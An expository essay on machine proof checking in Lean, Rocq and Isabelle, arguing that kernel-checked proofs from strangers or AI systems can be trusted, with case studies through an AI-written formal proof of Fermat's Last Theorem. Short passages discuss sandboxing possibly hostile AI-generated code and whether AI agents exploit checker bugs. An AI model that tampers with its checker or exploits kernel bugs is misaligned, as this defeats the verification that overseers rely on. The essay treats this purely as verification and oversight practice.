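# Machine proof checking as a basis for trusting contributions from untrusted humans and AI

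## What does a proof assistant check, and which part does the checking?

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, theorem statements and proofs in a formal language and checking that each proof follows the rules of a fixed logic. Well-known examples are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Mathematicians have used them to check the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, and engineers use them to prove that programs do what they should. The work used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The same paper reports that AI systems began to turn whole papers and textbooks into formal proofs in 2026.

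The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a formal proof. It is a comparatively small program that applies the rules of the logic and has no information about who wrote the proof, so the proof may come from a stranger or from a language model that sometimes makes things up. The rest of the system (the editor, the readable notation, the automation) helps someone produce a proof that the kernel will accept.

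### One theorem, from typed text to proof term

Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, includes a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. With different names and slightly different tactics, it looks like this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ m, n = 2 * m

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
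  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some m with n = 2 * m. The theorem's name comes next, followed by its statement: given numbers a and b, and assumptions `ha` that a is even and `hb` that b is even, a + b is even. The statement ends at the second `:=`. Everything after that is the proof, which an author could replace with a completely different one without changing the theorem.

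The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are programs that each build part of a proof. The first `obtain` uses the assumption that a is even to get a number j and the fact `hj` that a = 2 * j. The second does the same for b and k. Then `exact` gives j + k as the number whose double is a + b. Finally, `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces a by 2 * j and b by 2 * k, then multiplies out 2 * (j + k) with the library lemma `Nat.mul_add`, so that the two sides match.

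The kernel checks a translation of this text. According to Lean's reference manual, a parser first turns the characters into a tree, and elaboration then translates the tree into a much simpler and fully explicit core language. Elaboration includes running the tactics and filling in whatever the author left out, which can be a lot. For example, the textbook takes a function g of two numbers, with an assumption `hg` that g 0 0 = 0. The short proof `⟨0, hg⟩` then proves four different theorems, including "some x satisfies g x x = x" and "some x satisfies g x 0 = x". The elaborator uses the statement of each theorem to determine which property the author wants. The four resulting terms are fully explicit, and even the numeral 0 becomes an expression that specifies which kind of zero it is.

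For the sum of two even numbers, elaboration produces a proof term, an explicit formal object that records the proof. Without its bookkeeping it has roughly this shape:

```lean
fun a b ha hb =>
  Exists.elim ha (fun j hj =>
    Exists.elim hb (fun k hk =>
      Exists.intro (j + k) p))
```

Here p stands for the part of the term that `rw` built, a proof that a + b = 2 * (j + k). The term contains no tactics, and the kernel receives only the term and the statement.

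### Why checking a proof can mean checking a type

Most programming languages give each expression a type. The expression 3 is a number, "three" is a piece of text, and a compiler rejects a program that passes the text to a function on numbers. Lean's core language extends this idea to logic by treating a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "every x has property p" is a function that takes an x and returns a proof that this x has the property. A proof of "some x has property p" consists of a particular x and a proof that it has the property. A false proposition is a type with no members, so nobody can write an expression of that type.

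To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, identifies this comparison as the step that establishes whether a proof is correct.

A reader can follow the comparison for the theorem above by hand, starting from the innermost part. `Exists.intro` takes a number and a proof that this number has some property, and returns a proof that a number with the property exists. Here it takes j + k and p, and returns a proof of ∃ m, a + b = 2 * m. `Exists.elim` takes a proof that something exists and a function that proves a conclusion from any example of it, and returns a proof of that conclusion. The kernel checks at each layer that the inputs have the types the function requires. The whole term, including the outer `fun`, has the type "for all a and b, if a is even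 and b is even, then ∃ m, a + b = 2 * m". The theorem as stated ends in `IsEven (a + b)` instead, so the kernel unfolds the definition of `IsEven`, which makes the two types match, and accepts the theorem.

Suppose the author had offered j * k in place of j + k. `Exists.intro` would then require a proof that a + b = 2 * (j * k). The type of p is a different equation, no unfolding or calculation turns one into the other, and the kernel would reject the term. (In practice the elaborator would usually report the error first.)

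The kernel does some calculation: it can compute 2 + 3, so it accepts a proof of 2 + 3 = 5 that amounts to "both sides are the same". But it does no searching. Lean's kernel does not solve for omitted arguments, and its core language has no pattern matching or general recursion, so the elaborator must first fill in the arguments and translate pattern matching and recursion into simpler pieces. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which rebuilds the kernel in Lean itself, reduces the core language to six kinds of expression: variables, named constants, function definitions, function applications, "for all" types, and the universes to which types themselves belong.

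Named constants keep the terms small. The term for `even_plus_even` refers to `Nat.mul_add` by name and does not contain that lemma's proof, which the kernel checked when the lemma was added to the library. Naskrecki says in *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* that this sharing makes a library of 283,000 theorems feasible. Lean's logic also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a later theorem cannot depend on how an earlier one was proved.

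Rocq works the same way. Its *Core language* chapter defines a proof term as a term whose type corresponds to the theorem's statement, and the kernel as the type checker for such terms.

### Two designs for a kernel

Lean and Rocq keep the proof as an object, but another family of proof assistants discards it, originally to save memory. In 1972 Robin Milner built a proof checker at Stanford called LCF, for "Logic for Computable Functions". Its proofs quickly filled the memory of the computer, which dozens of researchers shared and which could address little more than one megabyte (Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). Milner solved this in the next version, Edinburgh LCF, by not storing the proofs. The term "LCF-style" refers to Edinburgh LCF, not to the Stanford system (Paulson 2025, *50 years of proof assistants*).

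In Edinburgh LCF, a theorem is a value of a special data type. A protected module contains the axioms and the inference rules, and each rule is a function that takes theorems and returns a theorem. One rule, for example, takes "p implies q" and "p" and returns "q". Milner designed the programming language ML, whose strict type checking prevents code outside the module from making a theorem any other way. If a program holds a value of the theorem type, some chain of valid inferences must have produced it, so the system does not need to store the chain. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an LCF-style system would apply the rules for "there exists" and for equality one after another, and would end up with the theorem but no record of j and k. Talia Ringer calls such proofs "ephemeral proof objects", as Paulson (2022) reports in *Memories*.

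Milner's design has many descendants. *From LCF to HOL* traces one line to HOL, a proof assistant originally for reasoning about hardware. Its current versions include HOL4 and HOL Light. Isabelle is another descendant, and *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, by Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, describes Milner's kernel as the foundation for everything in Isabelle. Users of these systems trust both the code inside the protected module and the ML implementation, because ML's type checker keeps the module closed. Someone who receives a theorem and doubts it usually has to rerun the author's proof script, because there is no finished proof to inspect.

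The other design meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn. A system satisfies it if every proof, however it was found, is expressed in a small language that a separate, fairly simple program can check. Rocq and Lean both qualify. Paulson says the checker can be written by somebody who "absolutely distrusts" the proof and relies only on the logic and their own program. Lean includes an exporter that writes proofs to a file for this purpose, and ammkrn judges that writing a checker for such files would take more than an afternoon but is within reach of a determined amateur. The drawbacks are the storage the proofs need and whatever complexity their logic adds.

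Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that stored proofs are a needless burden. He also objects that the type theories behind Rocq and Lean build inductive types and forms of recursion into the kernel, where a mistake can make the whole logic inconsistent. Isabelle and the HOL systems derive the same facilities from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot create a false theorem. Kernels of both kinds have had errors, and Paulson makes a good point about complexity. Carneiro says Lean's designers wanted a smaller kernel than Rocq's, but Lean 4 added arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and other features to the kernel for speed.

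But the complaint about complexity is separate from the complaint about storage, because a system could store proofs in a very simple logic. Stored proofs also have a use that Paulson's argument does not cover. Someone who receives a proof from an unknown author can check it with a program of their own choosing, without running anything the author wrote.

### Tactics, search programs and language models

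Both designs allow the tools that look for proofs to be unreliable. Tactics also go back to Milner, and Gordon's *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* credits Milner's theory of them with revolutionizing the architecture of proof assistants. An LCF tactic reduces a goal to smaller goals, and once it has dealt with them all, it must still call the protected rules to get a theorem. A tactic in Lean or Rocq must produce a proof term. If a bug in `rw` made it build a wrong p for the sum of two even numbers, p would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject it. If the bug only made `rw` use irrelevant lemmas, p would be longer than necessary but still a valid proof, and the kernel would correctly accept it. Lean's reference manual concludes more generally that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness.

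Aesop, a search program that writes Lean proofs, is built partly on a data type that Lean's logic forbids. Its developers marked the type `unsafe`, a label that lets programmers write such code but bars it from appearing in proofs. The kernel still checks every proof that Aesop finds, so Aesop can write proofs that the kernel accepts even though the kernel would reject Aesop itself. The kernel also checks proofs from `grind`, a newer and far more elaborate tactic that combines several reasoning engines. A June 2026 talk for the Lean project explained that `grind` produces ordinary proof terms.

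A proof assistant treats a language model as one more source of text. If the model cites a lemma that does not exist, elaboration fails. If it gets a real lemma's statement wrong, the types do not match. It may also try ten thousand bad proofs before a good one. These failures use computing time, but none of them adds a false theorem to the library. The model must not control the statement being proved. Naskrecki makes this explicit in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* with a teaching checker of 234 lines, where the system declares success only if the kernel accepts the finished proof term against the original goal, which the owner of the session has kept from the start.

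ammkrn attaches a condition. The claim that only the kernel needs trust holds for proofs that a user exports and checks separately. Someone who just looks at the message on Lean's own screen is also relying on the parser and the elaborator to have handed over the right things. Either way, the verdict is relative to the axioms that the user allows, of which Lean has three standard ones.

### How small is the kernel?

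Lean's developers call its kernel small, and it is small compared with what it checks. By Hales's count, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, held nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in October 2026, in 2.5 million lines from over 700 contributors. In a forum exchange, *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn roughly estimated that Lean's own kernel is about 20,000 lines of C++. Van Doorn warned that the boundary between the kernel and the rest of the code is not sharp, and that nobody seems to have tried to make the kernel as small as possible. Two separately written checkers that can handle all of Mathlib are only about 6,000 to 8,000 lines each, including code for displaying results.

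The library is about 125 times the size of the C++ kernel and more than 300 times the size of either outside checker. The kernel's twenty thousand lines are still a lot for one person to read carefully, and few users will try. But the kernel changes slowly while the library grows every day, so one careful reading of the kernel serves for every theorem added later. Checking is also fast. When Carneiro rechecked the Mathlib of the time and the libraries it depends on, the C++ kernel took about 45 minutes on a single thread of an Intel i7 processor, and the rebuilt kernel took 59 minutes.

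## Why can a checked proof be accepted without trusting its author?

Suppose a Lean file arrives from someone nobody has heard of, with a proof of a theorem that people care about. The recipient checks it and the kernel accepts it. To get from there to believing the theorem, the recipient needs five premises:

1. The kernel accepted this proof of this statement.
2. The kernel accepts only valid derivations, which are chains of steps that follow the rules of the logic.
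3. The logic and the axioms prove nothing false.
4. The check ran on these files and nothing interfered with it.
5. The statement means what the reader thinks it means.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the formal statement has a valid derivation. With premise 3, it follows that the statement is true, and with premise 5, that the claim in ordinary words is true too. Premise 4 supports premise 1, because an "accepted" message is not evidence of acceptance if some other program printed it.

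None of the premises is about the author, so the argument is the same whether the file came from an expert mathematician or a program that generates text at random. But the author's honesty can still affect whether the premises are true, because the author supplies the files and often writes the statement being proved.

The files matter for premise 4 because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could tamper with the computer that is checking it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes putting 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had generated with AI in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because such code could in theory delete all his files.

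The wording matters for premise 5. An author who drops the 2 from the definition of `IsEven`, leaving only n = m for some m, makes every number even and can then prove that 7 is even. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, but a reader who skipped the definition would be misled about what it proved.

Premises 2 and 3 concern software and a logic that existed before the author began. Writing a proof does not create a bug in them, though an author can search for an existing one, and kernels have had some. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

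Mathematicians went through much the same list in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a particular function equals zero, and the proof is 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. It relies on three checks rather than on Alpöge's standing as a mathematician. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that definition, and several separately written checkers accepted an inert export of the proof, where malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

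### Why checking costs less than finding

Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that four fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample by computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides of the equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ equal 61,917,364,224. Finding these five numbers took about two centuries, but anyone can check them with pencil and paper in a few minutes, and the check works even if the person who supplied them is dishonest.

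Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. A checker is given each step and only has to test whether the rules allow it. Someone looking for a proof has to choose the steps, and with ten plausible choices at each point, there are 10³⁰ ways to write thirty steps. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) presents the argument that finding proofs is provably hard for computers, but adds that this argument concerns a problem with infinitely many instances. A machine may therefore still find a proof of a particular theorem, as AI systems now often do.

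Checking can be fast even for enormous proofs. The exported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis fills about 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in a little over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also published the files and commands, so anyone with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

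The 13 million lines that Buzzard put in a sandbox were a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Hales, Anthropic's AI wrote it in 11 days. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory while compiling the proof, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This made the check possible but weakened premise 4 a little, because the author was now supplying the computer as well as the files.

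A short proof can also be impossible to check. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) gives an example with the Ackermann function, whose values grow so fast that no computer could calculate ack(100). A proof that ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 can't be checked if the checker has to calculate ack(100) first. If the author instead proves that n − n = 0 for every n and applies that, the checker finishes immediately. The author has to find a proof of the second kind, because the checker accepts a proof only after it finishes checking it.

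A project can take submissions from anyone if a kernel checks the proofs, because a bad proof then uses up only some computing time. When experts have to read every proof, each bad one takes hours of their time, so they have a good reason to reject strangers' work unread. Someone still has to read the statements, and that can become the bottleneck. Number 10's *A Public Experiment in Industrial-Scale Math Proof Production* (2026) describes Left to Solve, a website that invites people to point their AI agents at 45,232 open problems. Thousands of results that passed the site's mechanical check still needed further judgment, and many answered the wrong question.

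### How refereeing compares

Mathematics journals have long accepted proofs without using kernels to check them. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes the usual stages by which a proof gains acceptance. The author explains the proof to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft, and then sends a polished version to a journal, whose referees decide whether it convinces them. After publication, readers and reviewing journals examine it again. Nobody in this process reduces the argument to axioms. A referee typically reads some steps closely, tries an example or two, and accepts the rest if it looks like the kind of argument that works.

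This process catches errors, but it can be slow. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went away to think about it further. If both groups had written formal proofs, a sound kernel would have rejected at least one of them.

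A referee who reads only part of a proof closely has to guess whether the rest is correct, and the author's record is sensible evidence. A gap that looks like an omitted routine step in an established specialist's paper looks like a mistake in a stranger's, and the referee may stop reading there. Even a famous author's proof may not be read closely. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. De Moura (2025), in *Verified Collaboration*, quotes him as having "some small lingering doubts".

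Reputation also works as a deterrent. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, note that the American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable proposals for short talks at its meetings. They argue that this policy is workable partly because a speaker who presents nonsense to a room of mathematicians loses standing.

A kernel checks every step of a proof, whether the author is Scholze or a stranger, so the author's record adds no evidence that the derivation is valid. The kernel also rejects careless derivations, so reputation isn't needed to deter them. Reputation still has some use for premise 5, because an author with a good reputation to protect has a reason to describe the formal statement honestly.

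### Credit without trust

De Moura, who created Lean, says, "You don't need to trust me to use my proofs." On an ordinary paper, the author's name identifies whom to credit and also gives readers a reason to trust the contents. If readers can rely on a checker for that trust, a community still has to decide who gets credit, but it can do so on other grounds. One person may have had the idea, another may have written the definitions, a third may have chosen the statement, and an AI system may have written most of the proof. How people divide the credit doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts the proof.

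Mathematicians sometimes separate accepting a proof from crediting its author. Kempe's proof of the four color theorem was wrong, but later work on the problem used his main technique, which still carries his name. Formal proofs can make this separation routine. A project can use an anonymous proof that it has checked, and it can credit someone for a good idea even if it rejects their proof.

A check establishes that the formal statement has a proof. It has no bearing on whether the problem was worth solving or who should get the credit, though these questions are easily confused with correctness. While people were checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the astrophysicist Angela Collier posted a joke in the voice of someone who wants credit for a 250,000-page AI proof that they do not understand and that nobody can check. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the programmer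 who blogs as sunshowers (2026) replied that people can check it and that many have. That is right, but whether someone deserves credit for a proof they do not understand is a fair question that no checker can answer. Left to Solve treats a check as if it settled the question of credit. According to Number 10, its advertising promises that a mechanically checked result establishes the contributor's place in mathematical history.

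### Is proof a social process?

De Millo and colleagues wrote their 1979 paper against program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software is correct. They start from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They describe a proof as a message that people retell in their own words. People also find other proofs (Gauss had at least half a dozen for the law of quadratic reciprocity), generalize the result and use it elsewhere, and their confidence grows as it survives all this. De Millo and colleagues argue that a formal verification is too long and dull for anyone to read, so it can't go through this process and people can only believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They also argue that an automatic verifier would never report success on a real program.

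Forty years after the paper appeared, Lipton (2019) reported in *A Polemical Overreach?* that the computer scientist Harry Lewis had chosen it for a collection of 46 classic papers, and that a colleague of Lewis's had complained of its "polemical overreach".

Pollack agrees that a proof needs a social process but argues that a formal proof can have one. He divides the reader's problem into two questions. A small program can answer the first, "Is it a theorem?", by checking whether the file really contains a derivation in the logic. The second, "What theorem is it?", is about what the formal statement means, and only a person can answer it. That person doesn't have to read the whole proof, only the statement, any assumptions it still depends on, and the definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends the same division of labour for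 overseeing AI, with a human checking the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checking the long, mechanical part.

The social process then applies to the checker. Many people can read it, rewrite it in another programming language and run it on the same proof. Pollack rejects cryptographic certificates that some tool has checked a theorem, because a checker should accept a theorem only after checking a proof of it. This seems a good answer to the charge of blind faith. Very few people will ever read a 17-million-line proof, but those who doubt it can recheck it with a program that they or someone they trust wrote.

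Pollack admits that the answer is incomplete. He hoped that believing a formal proof would raise no new problems compared with believing an ordinary one, but he concludes that it does, because a machine check works only if the hardware behaves as physics predicts, which readers cannot confirm by reasoning alone. He also argues that it would be "incredible" for independent machines and compilers to make the same mistake and wrongly accept the same proof.

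The 1979 paper's practical predictions have held up less well than its philosophical argument. It discussed a hypothetical 20,000-line verification of a small program, and kernels now accept mathematical proofs hundreds of times longer. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, says that AI has made verification faster and easier to fit into ordinary software development. But the 1979 paper also pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step to a formal specification must be informal too. That objection is still correct, and it applies to mathematics at premise 5.

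DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors, returned to the subject in November 2026, after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, some of them with Lean proofs. They argue that machine checking only hides the need for trust, because a mathematician who accepts these proofs must trust the AI model's hidden reasoning, the translation of that reasoning into Lean, the Lean compiler and the kernel. Trust in the compiler and the kernel is indeed needed, under premises 2 and 4. But the mathematician need not trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks only the resulting proof term, and the translation matters only where it affects the statement. DeMillo and Lipton also write, about machine-generated proofs and other grounds for belief, that "None should acquire epistemic authority on the basis of provenance alone," a rule that kernel checking satisfies more strictly than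 refereeing does.

### Is it an appeal to authority?

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he holds that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who tries to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists until the argument forces them to accept it. Friedman thinks Lean mechanizes the skeptic, but he finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a human one.

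He is right that most people rely on authority. Nearly everyone who now believes the Riemann Hypothesis has run no checker and relies on reports from people who have. Those who run one rely on its programmers unless they read the code, which few will do. Pollack would say that someone who reads and understands a checker has first-hand but indirect grounds for belief, because they have used their own judgment on the mechanism instead of on the proof.

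But ordinary mathematics does not meet Friedman's standard either. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) observes that an individual mathematician often has no access to a theorem's proof. Paulson's *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) discusses the view that a proof is convincing once the mathematical community accepts it, even if its members cannot survey it. Paulson says this sounds a bit like "justification by faith", and adds that machines are much harder to convince than a knowledgeable mathematician.

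People who accept checked proofs still rely on an authority, but it is a few proof checkers instead of the author. These checkers are the same for every theorem, and anyone may inspect or replace them. Without them, people would have to judge each new author, and they would have little to go on when the author is unknown or an AI system.

### What if nobody understands the proof?

A kernel can accept a proof that teaches nobody anything. *Epistemic Value of Proof* criticizes the view that correctness is the ultimate goal of proof, and warns that people who build automated provers often use it to justify their aims. DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-verified proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified, and that a proof is effectively useless if a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it.

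Once people know a statement is true, they can stop looking for counterexamples and use it in other proofs, so "effectively zero" goes too far, though the complaint about understanding is fair. Sunshowers relays a distinction between a proof, which people can understand, and a certificate, which a machine can verify, and accepts that in these terms the Riemann Hypothesis has only a certificate so far. The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise declared full confidence in the result within a day and left explaining its new ideas for later.

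A certificate may also be a good starting point for finding an explanation. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests searching for shorter versions of an AI-written proof by replacing repeated patterns with named lemmas and by using concepts from a shared library. Letovsky presents this as a hypothesis, and a shorter proof is not always clearer. But a checker can confirm that each rewritten version still proves the same theorem, so people can simplify the proof without worrying about introducing errors.

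People can trust a checked proof without understanding it, but only if someone understands the statement it proves. In Xena, Buzzard gives the example of an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed for its formal statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and when he wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Until somebody understands those definitions, nobody can be sure which theorem the kernel accepted.

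## Which projects have taken proofs from strangers and AI systems, and who got the credit?

Since 2020, several large projects have used a kernel to combine proofs by people who barely knew each other, and AI companies have published formal proofs that their models wrote. These projects still needed people to settle the statement of the final theorem and to decide whose names went on the result.

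### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The theorem Peter Scholze wanted checked in 2020 is part of his work with Dustin Clausen on "liquid" vector spaces, a theory for doing analysis with the methods of algebra. Its proof draws on several distant fields, and Scholze said that while looking for the proof he was "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'". Commelin and Topaz (2023) quote this remark in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* and explain how the team they led dealt with the same problem. The team, about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists, finished the Lean proof on 14 July 2022.

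The team divided the work with a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that splits a proof into definitions and lemmas, with a sketch of the argument for each. Software links every item to its Lean code and draws a graph showing the dependencies between items and how much is finished. *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021) says that the blueprint for another Lean project spelled out many "obvious" steps that a paper would omit, and that writing it took no knowledge of Lean.

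A toy blueprint for the sum of three even numbers could have two items:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  sorry

theorem even_sum_three (a b c : Nat)
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) (hc : IsEven c) :
    IsEven (a + b + c) :=
  even_plus_even (a + b) c (even_plus_even a b ha hb) hc
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles the file with a warning and records the gap as an axiom. One contributor can therefore finish `even_sum_three` while another is still working on `even_plus_even`, and they only have to agree on the statement of `even_plus_even`. When the missing proof arrives, the kernel checks it against that statement, and the proof of `even_sum_three` doesn't change.

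Commelin and Topaz used this method at every level. They wrote down what an object or lemma had to do, broke it into simpler parts, each with its own statement, and repeated the process for each part. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2022), Commelin says that contributors could pick subprojects that suited them without understanding the big picture, and rely on the proof checker to ensure that everything would fit together. According to a talk for the Lean project, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections.

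The kernel could not check whether the team had defined Scholze's objects correctly. The final statement is only a few lines of Lean and looks much like Scholze's own, but its symbols stand for long chains of definitions. According to *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), Commelin warned that a bad definition, malicious or accidental, can make a theorem trivial to prove. The team therefore wrote a test suite that lets readers test whether the defined objects behave as they should. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* also explains the notation. *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) recommends the same kind of test for definitions in AI-written proofs.

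The theorem is still named after Clausen and Scholze, and the team got the credit for checking it. Commelin (2023) describes the project in *Liquid Tensor Experiment* as joint work with Scholze, the Lean community, eleven other named people and "many others".

### A pseudonymous proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a short table of rules. The fifth Busy Beaver value, S(5), is the most steps that a five-state, two-symbol machine can take before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is the maximum, someone had to show that each of 181,385,789 machines either stops within that many steps or never stops.

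Earlier work on such problems required a lot of trust from readers. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, recall that Allen Brady finished his 1983 proof for four states by reading printouts of the remaining machines and determining "to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would ever stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines undecided, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and others found its results hard to confirm.

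In 2022 Tristan Stérin started bbchallenge, an online project to settle which five-state Turing machines eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Contributors wrote "deciders", programs that recognize whole families of machines that never stop. Before the project relied on a decider, an independent contributor had to reproduce it with matching results, and somebody had to write an ordinary proof that it was correct. In the spring of 2024, a contributor who goes by mxdys surprised the group with a complete proof in Rocq, then called Coq. The proof establishes that its deciders are correct, then lists all the machines and runs the deciders on them inside Rocq, which made the old validation procedure obsolete.

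The kernel's acceptance of the proof established that the list missed no machine and that every verdict was right. People still had to read one 121-line file, which contains the main statement and its definitions. Blanchard and colleagues say that reading it requires no Coq expertise. The proof also depends on one widely accepted axiom, that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. Coq experts later joined the team to review the stranger's proof and make sure it did not exploit a bug in Coq.

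The paper lists as authors the people whose contributions were key to the result, in alphabetical order, along with the bbchallenge Collaboration as a whole. Some appear only under pseudonyms, including mxdys. Blanchard and colleagues think welcoming anonymity helped contributors feel at ease; most contributors have no academic affiliation and have never met in person. They also didn't give mxdys all the credit for finishing the proof, because the proof incorporates almost all of the group's two years of work and many new ideas.

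Georgiev is also an author. A simplified and improved version of a technique from the 2003 program decides more than 99.87% of the machines, excluding those that simply loop. People could see that the idea was good without having to trust the Pascal code.

### Fifty contributors and 22 million implications

Shortly after the Busy Beaver announcement, Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which used Lean from the start. It studied sets with a single operation that combines any two elements into one. The goal was to determine, for every pair of the 4,694 simplest equations that such an operation can satisfy, whether one equation implies the other.

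For example, x ◇ y = y ◇ x does not imply (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). Let the elements be rock, paper and scissors, and let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays y (or x itself if the two are the same). The order of the players doesn't matter, so the first equation holds. The second fails because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. A table with three rows and three columns is therefore enough to disprove the implication.

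Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that the project had answered all 22,028,942 such questions by 14 April 2025, with help from more than fifty contributors. About 37% of the implications are true. Each contributor claimed a task and submitted the result. Scripts then compiled the code and ran two further checking tools, and a person reviewed it before it was added to the project. Earlier online collaborations in mathematics had relied on human moderators to check contributions, which would have been infeasible with 22 million questions. Many of the informal proofs that participants proposed contained serious errors.

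The project formalized 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones for the kernel to check, less than 3% of the 22 million total, because checking them all would have taken too long to compile. Programs outside Lean derived the rest with simple rules, such as that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A bug in those programs could put a wrong answer in the final table without any kernel catching it. Bolan and colleagues say a single Lean theorem covering the whole table is possible in principle.

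Automated theorem provers, specialized programs that search for proofs by logical rules, were much more effective at producing proofs than the large language models then available to the public. The project used language models mostly to write code for its visualization tools, although participants had hoped they would write many of the proofs. Some questions could not be settled by any automatic method. The hardest one took several months, and several people contributed to its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

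The maintainers reviewed the definitions, statements and scripts. They also excluded proof methods that required trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The project had too few maintainers at first and, as a result, built its own theory of "free magmas" before anyone noticed that Mathlib already had one. The duplicate was sound, so the kernel accepted it.

The paper lists 34 authors in alphabetical order, with Tao thirtieth. No theorem prover is listed as an author, but the acknowledgements thank several developers of Vampire, one of the provers the project used.

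### Thirteen million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, two years after Tao's project began, Anthropic's language model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is far larger than the one from Tao's project, with 13 million lines containing 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. A typical instruction was to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", according to the company's announcement.

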